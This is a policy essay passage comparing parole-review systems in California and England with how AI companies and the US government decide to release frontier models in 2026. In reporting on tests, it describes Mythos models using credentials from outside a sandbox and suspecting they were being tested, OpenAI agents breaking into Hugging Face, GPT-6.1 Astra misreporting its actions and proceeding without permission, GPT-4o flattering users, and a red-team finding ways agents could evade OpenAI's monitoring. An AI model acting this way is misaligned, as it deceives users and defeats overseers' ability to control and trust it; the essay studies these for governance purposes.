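### What courts changed in California

Courts were reluctant to replace the federal guidelines with their own judgment. In *Battle v. Norton* (1973), a federal court in Connecticut rejected an early challenge to the guidelines. In 1976, appeals courts upheld the Commission's practice of rating the crime described in the file, even if it was more serious than the crime of conviction. These rulings settled which facts the Commission could consider, but did not ensure that examiners had the facts right or added up the points correctly.

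A court can have a much larger effect by changing the question officials must answer. Sandra Lawrence murdered her lover's wife in 1971. California's parole board found her suitable for release four times, and each time a governor blocked her release, using a power over murder cases that voters had created in 1988. Courts had generally upheld such refusals if "some evidence" supported the reasons given. When the reason was the seriousness of the crime, the facts of a murder nearly always met that standard.

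In *In re Lawrence* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled for Lawrence by four votes to three. It kept the lenient standard under which officials needed only "some evidence" to deny parole, but required that evidence to show that the prisoner is dangerous now. The seriousness of an old crime is not enough unless something else in the record connects it to present danger.

California's parole board approved more than seven times as many releases of life-term prisoners in 2014 as in 2007, the year before the *Lawrence* ruling. These are counts of approved releases, not grant rates, and the ruling was not the only change in that period. Jerry Brown, who became governor in 2011, blocked a far smaller share of releases than his predecessors, and a 2013 law gave earlier hearings to people who had committed their crimes as minors. *Lawrence* probably contributed a good deal to the increase,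 because it removed the most common reason for refusing prisoners who had long since reformed.

The board's grant rate has declined since 2018 with *Lawrence* still in force, so the decision did not fix the rate at a new level. On the same day as *Lawrence*, in *In re Shaputis*, the court upheld a governor's refusal to release a man who had killed his wife, partly because he lacked insight into what he had done. Insight is harder to check than the facts of a crime, so officials who wanted to refuse someone still had a reason that a court was unlikely to question.

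### England after the Worboys case

Late in 2017 the Parole Board for England and Wales decided to release John Worboys, a London taxi driver convicted in 2009 of 19 offenses against 12 women. The police suspected him of attacking many more. The justice minister chose not to challenge the decision, but two victims did. In March 2018 the High Court overturned it because the board had failed to inquire into the other allegations. The judges sent the case back to the board without ruling that Worboys was too dangerous to release. A new panel refused him parole that November.

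The court also struck down a rule that prohibited the board from disclosing anything about its proceedings. The board soon began to give victims summaries of its decisions. It issued 2,118 summaries in 2024/25, when it made about 17,200 decisions. According to the Parole Board's account of that year, they went mainly to victims, but also to some journalists, researchers and other members of the public.

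In 2019 the government added a quicker alternative to going to court. Either the prisoner or the justice minister can ask the board to reconsider a decision on the ground that it was irrational or procedurally unfair, and victims can ask the minister to apply. This avoids two weaknesses of the federal Appeals Board, because the reviewer has a standard to apply and either side can request a review.

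Later changes were less balanced. According to Russell Webster's *Inside the Parole Board* (2025), a 2024 law lets the minister refer some decisions about the most serious offenders to the High Court, but only after the board has decided to release someone. There is no equivalent referral when the board refuses release.

The board's release rate fell from 28 percent in 2023/24 to 23 percent the following year, excluding recommendations for transfer to an open prison. It released 4,370 prisoners and refused 11,355 in the first year, then released 3,872 and refused 12,790 in the second. The new referral power cannot have blocked any releases in this period, because it was still not in force in July 2025. NZ Herald's *Gary Glitter among criminals denied freedom as UK parole board toughens approach* reports other possible causes, including a stricter release test for some prisoners and the appointment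 of more former police officers to the board. For a time, the government also barred psychologists and probation officers from recommending release.

The Parole Board says that under 0.5 percent of the people it releases are convicted of a serious further offense. If the roughly 500 people no longer being released were typical of those the board used to release, keeping them in prison would prevent two or three such convictions. They were probably riskier than average, so the number could be higher.

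### Review that runs in one direction

Many of these reviews covered only one kind of decision. In Wisconsin in the 1950s, officials reviewed only grants of parole. California's governors have used their power almost entirely to stop releases. The federal appeals process favored prisoners because the Commission's policy did not allow an appeal to produce a harsher result. The Attorney General could appeal lenient decisions, but GAO found no sign that this had ever happened. The Commission had no system for informing prosecutors of its decisions.

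One-sided review shifts the results even if the reviewer is fair. Suppose the guideline range is 16 to 20 months, and the four examiners from the earlier example give the same prisoner 12, 16, 20 and 24 months. The reviewer moves any term outside the range to its nearest end, but only if someone requests a review.

| Who can ask for review | Terms after review (months) | Average | Standard deviation |
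|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12, 16, 20, 24 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Only prisoners | 12, 16, 20, 20 | 17 | 3.3 |
| Only the government | 16, 16, 20, 24 | 19 | 3.3 |
| Either side | 16, 16, 20, 20 | 18 | 2.0 |

Review reduces noise the most, without changing the average decision, when either side can request it. If only one side can, noise still falls, but the average shifts in that side's favor. The shift may grow over time if examiners dislike being reversed, because they can avoid reversal by favoring the outcome that nobody can challenge. Parole boards already have more to fear from a bad release than from a wrong refusal, so reviewing only approvals adds to the pressure to refuse.

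Appeals can be unbalanced even when both sides may bring them, because a minister has lawyers and hears about notorious cases from the press, while a refused prisoner may have neither a lawyer nor public sympathy. One remedy is for the board to look for doubtful refusals itself. California does something similar when it decides whether to bring forward a refused prisoner's next hearing. *Significant Events as of 5.1.26* (2026), a report from the state's prison department (CDCR), shows that 1,547 cases received a full review in 2025 and 648 of them were given an earlier hearing date. Of the resulting hearings, 30 percent ended in parole, somewhat more than the board's overall rate. The review seems to find some stronger cases among people the board had turned down, though it does not reverse the original refusal.

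### A checklist for designing review

1. Draw a random sample from all decisions, including approvals, refusals and cases nobody has appealed. If refusals greatly outnumber approvals, sample each group separately so that both are large enough to study.
2. Hide the original decision until the reviewer has recorded an independent one. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may only check that it looks reasonable.
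3. Check some files against outside records, such as those of the police or prosecutors. Otherwise the reviewer will repeat any mistake caused by missing information.
4. Write down what justifies a reversal. Misapplied rules, factual errors and unexplained departures are fairly easy to define. If reviewers may also substitute their own judgment, have several of them decide the same cases and measure how far they differ.
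5. Let both sides request a review, and let the reviewer change the decision in either direction. If fairness to applicants rules out harsher results on appeal, use the random sample to find decisions that were too lenient and correct the guidelines for future cases.
6. Separate errors that could have changed the outcome from those that could not, and report both.
7. Report reversals as a share of the cases reviewed and as a share of all decisions. From time to time, include a few test files with known errors to see whether reviewers find them.
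8. Set a deadline that leaves time for a successful appeal to matter. The National Appeals Board had 60 days by law, and missed that limit in 86 percent of its cases in 1980.
9. Make a named official responsible for turning findings into clearer rules and better training. The English Parole Board's plan for 2026 to 2028 commits it to do this with reconsidered cases, court rulings and its own quality checks.
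10. Require the board to answer an auditor's recommendations publicly by a fixed date, since an auditor usually has no power to enforce them.

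## How AI companies decide to release a model

An AI company that considers releasing a model has built the model, written the criteria for release and run most of the tests. The criteria appear in a safety framework, a published document in which the company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At the leading companies the decision runs roughly as follows:

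1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers.
2. They compare the results with the thresholds in the framework.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or limits access to customers it has vetted.
4. Staff write a report on the model's capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk.
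5. Executives decide, sometimes with advice from an internal committee or approval from the board.

### From test results to a threshold

Most thresholds describe a kind of harm in words rather than setting a test score. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could replace the few hundred specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cannot test for that directly, so it asks people to work on difficult research problems with the model's help and judges the model by how well they do.

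In the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but asked what higher number would have changed it. Federal parole examiners could compare a prisoner's score with published bands, but Anthropic's staff have no bands for their measurements.

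A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, so part of the drop could reflect better detection of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict, and relies partly on other evidence, such as records of how its own staff use the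 models.

### Rules and judgment at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of them could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses a similar idea, the critical capability level. The companies differ in which decisions they settle by rule and which they leave to judgment.

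| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | Version 3, September 2025 |
| Main fixed rule | Publish a risk report every 3 to 6 months, and a separate analysis when releasing a significantly more capable model | Have safeguards in place before releasing a "High" model, and already during development for a "Critical" one | Write a safety case before general release of a model that reaches a critical level |
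| Left to judgment | Whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its benefits justify the risk | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough | Whether the safety case is adequate |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| Exceptions | The company must report noteworthy deviations, usually in its next risk report | Leaders may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them | The company aims to tell governments about serious risks it has not controlled |
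| If rivals take less care | May use this as a reason to proceed, with approval from the board and trustees | May relax its requirements, but must announce it | May adopt fewer of its planned measures |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. The table's third row shows three different tests for acceptable risk, so the same model could pass at one company and fail at another.

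Anthropic's duty to report deviations resembles a departure log, but the company decides which deviations are noteworthy, and the public may learn of them months later. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least 200 employees receive each unredacted risk report, so several people inside the company could notice a bad decision. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not assess whether the decisions were good.

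OpenAI's framework is more specific about when safeguards must exist than about how good they must be. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance. OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026, describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and public release.

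*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its framework because its next model, Astra, was close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. New monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* (Business Today) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president, as saying that staff are "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs meet the new requirements.

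It is less clear who at OpenAI carries out the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained something close to a mandatory guideline. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed release only if a model was far enough from the next capability threshold or the stronger safeguards were ready.

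On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule. The current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

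Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. In the first, it has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them.

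In the intermediate case, a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, or safeguards that outsiders cannot assess. Anthropic does not promise in its policy to delay in that case, but writes that it would strongly consider doing so. This is probably the usual case, since several companies now release models of similar ability within months of one another.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because rivals pose the same risks anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the risk report. The company must also publish its comparison with competitors. Under OpenAI's equivalent clause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections,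 as long as the overall level of risk does not rise. The framework also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than that developer. This prevents a company from copying the least careful competitor, but standards can still fall a long way if each developer in turn lowers its protections to just above those of a less careful rival.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", mainly because Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Its board must approve each change. It also publishes a list of differences, so outsiders can follow the changes, though they would have a harder time proving that the company had broken a promise.

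### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), predates that rewrite. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

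Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated that a framework matching the best company's score on each criterion would score 54 percent. A company at the median could therefore triple its score by copying the best parts of other companies' frameworks.

The largest gap was in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75 percent and the median company 20. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and three others mentioned a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, so outsiders cannot predict what they will do.

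These percentages measure what companies write down, so a careless company with a good document could outscore a careful company with a short one. The low scores are therefore better evidence of vague documents than of danger. The benchmark also comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and the companies never agreed to it.

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they will accept. In established risk management, an organization sets criteria for acceptable risk first, then analyzes the risk and compares it with those criteria, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe. Their paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, identifies unsolved problems in both risk acceptance and deployment decisions, and warns that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established methods. Anthropic partly reverses the usual order, since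 its executives weigh benefits against risks after seeing the analysis, with no numerical limit set beforehand. They can therefore take unexpected findings into account, but the level of risk they accept can also rise with each new model.

### Discretion in practice

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their worse impulses. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. No threshold in OpenAI's framework covered flattery. The decision makers gave the test and trial results more weight than the impressions of testers who had noticed something those results missed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and committed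 to letting such impressions block future releases.

A year and a half later, in September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on similar grounds. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the company has to find "the right line" between staying within instructions and giving up too easily, as Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so OpenAI had some reference point, but neither article mentions a fixed level of deception at which a model fails.

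Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the top level of its published scale, for cyberattacks. This meant Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards at that level, and the company described the ones it would release Astra with. The highest danger rating therefore did not prevent release, although a failing with no published threshold did.

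Anthropic has made more use of partial release. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, because the model was very good at finding unknown flaws in software. Mint's *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that the company considered the model too dangerous to release widely. About 50 organizations had access at first, and about 200 by early June. That month Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to vetted defenders of computer systems.

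Anthropic judged Fable's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The main evidence, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), is that outsiders had tried for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for any request. This is a useful test, though Anthropic had not announced in advance that 1,000 hours would be enough. Chris Boehm, an executive at a security firm, thought competition was part of the reason for the release. Boehm also pointed out that a tool for finding flaws does little for the industry's security when only 200 organizations have it, so holding it back also had a drawback.

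By November Anthropic had changed its mind about what was enough to justify a release. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it postponed the launches because its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei said the training delay was a precaution and no incident had prompted it, and he acknowledged that the delays were costly.

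Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry should slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic chose to pause nine months after it gave up its promise to do so, which shows that a company can hold a model back without a binding rule, but not how long such a decision lasts. Anthropic has not published a test that its safeguards must pass before releases resume, so outsiders cannot tell whether it will end the pause because the safeguards improved or because a rival released something better. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how a long pause would affect the company commercially.

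### Disputes over whether a company kept its word

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some of its own lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had omitted standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area could not establish the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created little risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement. The reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse. Still, Anthropic dealt with the delay and the unproven margin partly by loosening its rules, and it alone decided that this was the right remedy.

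A more serious dispute followed in May 2025. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the fourth level still had no full definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. The company was following the policy then in force, but it had dropped the promise in a revision without mentioning this in the main public summary. Readers could find the change only in a marked-up copy of the document.

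The dispute over Mythos 5.2 is about whether it crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is a doubling of the rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz objected that no one who had read METR's estimate could be confident of that.

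To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI began to help. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Suppose that the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 10 units of progress a year, and that without AI the rate would by now have fallen to 6. If AI raises it to 12, AI has doubled the rate, but 12 is only 1.2 times the earlier record, so the model stays below the threshold.

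METR's factor of 1.9 therefore does not settle the question, especially because it refers to a more advanced internal model. But Anthropic had clarified this point in its July revision, four months before it applied the definition. It argued that a steady overall rate of progress gives no reason to expect runaway growth. That may be right, but if progress without AI is slowing down, AI could be doing half the work or more before the company has to declare the threshold crossed.

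Crossing the threshold would have classified the model as "highly capable" but would not have stopped the release. That classification activates Anthropic's conditional promises to delay and requires an outside review if the company redacts important parts of its risk report. Anthropic therefore decides for itself whether one of its main external checks applies. Since April 2026 the trustees have also been able to request a review, which partly closes this gap.

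### What outside testers can see and do

METR and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such testers depend on the company for access. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination", so testers can advise against a release but cannot prevent it.

Under Anthropic's policy, formal reviewers of its risk reports see almost everything. They must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. The trustees must approve the choice of reviewer. The weakness is that executives have already approved the report by the time reviewers comment. Reviewers receive it up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to respond. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

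In September 2026 Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first participants. They work on site in a secure environment, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes with the company and the timing of publication. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the programs but argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators full employee-like access, largely because both want to protect trade secrets.

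Closer access has already produced findings that a test of the finished model would have missed. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks of work by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, on the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. They found several ways an agent could have avoided detection and learned that one important kind of training was not monitored when they began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such training for its most capable models. The researchers had no power to order this change, but they had enough access to explain why the system needed it.

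### What law and agreement require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

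The law also leaves companies to write the document that binds them. Anthropic's policy notes that the company handles California's SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for that law and the European code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. A company might therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without violating the framework it wrote for the law. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has written one document for the law and another "for real".

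New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law will require published frameworks and set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the audits begin in 2028. Until then, no American state requires anyone outside a company to check whether it followed its framework.

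The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets set criteria. The regulator therefore has some control over the framework's contents, which the California law leaves to the company. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

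The newest American arrangement is a voluntary accord that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed with President Trump in September. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives January 31, 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are set. The accord does not require companies to get an auditor's approval before releasing a model. Federal officials had already intervened more directly that summer. They used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and they had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

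## Government review of AI models under unpublished rules

American officials intervened over individual AI models in the summer of 2026. They also wrote a general review procedure, showed it to a few companies and refused to publish it. They call the procedure voluntary, but the export controls on Anthropic's models gave companies reason to doubt that. The procedure resembles the secret law that Davis found in banking regulation, except that outsiders also cannot tell how far companies have to obey it.

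### The June order

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested models by agreement with their developers. On May 5 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models before release. Six days later Reuters found that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

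An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days to examine a model. President Trump worried that this would slow innovation and dropped it, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

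1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of important systems.

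In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The text does not limit how long the partners' exclusive access may last.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on model review authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not rule out blocking models, because the disclaimer covers only that section and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

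In May, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier looked for a law that would let the president compel companies to submit their models. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they considered three, including the Defense Production Act, and thought each would be a weak legal basis. They recommended a short voluntary testing period instead. Their list did not include the export-control law that the government used five weeks later.

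### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) states that the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and that no one had used this export-control power on an AI model before. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure it was following the order.

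Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fable could give users information about security flaws when they directed it to websites. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, thought such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

An unnamed official gave Axios a different reason. The official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes this account and calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic could address the first reason by repairing its safeguards, but it had no control over the government's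 security. Because the government published no reasons, customers could not tell which condition had to be met before the models returned.

Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and lifted them after private negotiations. Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of trusted partners. The department removed all controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1, with safeguards that passed more requests to weaker models. That change suggests the flaw in the safeguards mattered, but no published finding confirms it.

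The new review process could not have produced this decision. The agencies had until August 1 to design their tests, and Commerce had only an advisory role in designing them.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, two weeks after the export order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. It had planned a general launch, but the government asked for a limited one. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

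The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes these statements, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. By the day of the limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly described the June order as an involuntary licensing system in practice. This is a reasonable reading, but OpenAI had other motives to cooperate. Ball and Frazier had pointed out that no company wants to be known for skipping a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks.

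Whether the system amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic apparently refused once and lost its models for nineteen days. One case is enough to make other companies cautious, but it does not establish that the government would do the same again.

### A finished framework that nobody may read

The agencies finished the review framework on time. On August 4, officials described it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and said it would stay private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) first reported the decision and noted that the June order did not require publication. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the officials had given them little guidance even in private.

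The framework is known to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, although officials told the companies that this could change. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant's view that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for Chinese open models, but the exemption also covers American ones. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the pre-release review excludes the releases that are hardest to reverse.

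In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the agencies carried out the order, so the public lost another source of information. The unit continued testing, but only for the government.

OpenAI chose to disclose that it submitted its Astra model for review in September, and Altman called the process "productive". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results or disclose that it took place.

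### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal offices on September 1. The group supports rigorous safety tests but objects to the secrecy around them (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

The government soon released 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026) learned little from them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release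 Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the refusal. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The index also lists a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The other 46 pages consist of 28 messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, which name trusted partners cleared for early access.

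The government relies on three FOIA exemptions to withhold the framework itself, including one for properly classified information. In August, however, an official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that calling things unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the official spoke imprecisely or the government classified some of the document later, and the index does not show which.

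Another exemption protects internal deliberations and communications with the president. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". He has some support in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies can't use the deliberations exemption to hide the rules they actually apply. The Court cited Davis on Congress's dislike of secret law. The government could answer that a voluntary framework is not law, which makes the dispute over licensing relevant to the lawsuit. Even if Protect Democracy won that argument, it would have to overcome the exemption for classified information and a third one, based on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these grounds by early November.

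In the newest federal step, the White House published deadlines on December 3 for the September accord. These concern company audits, not the review framework. The companies will also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the commitments are public, so anyone can check whether a company has met them.

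### What outsiders know about the process

| Part of the process | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The NSA's director sets it, based on cyber abilities | The level, the evidence required, and whether other dangers count |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | When the period starts, whether officials can extend it, and what happens when it ends |
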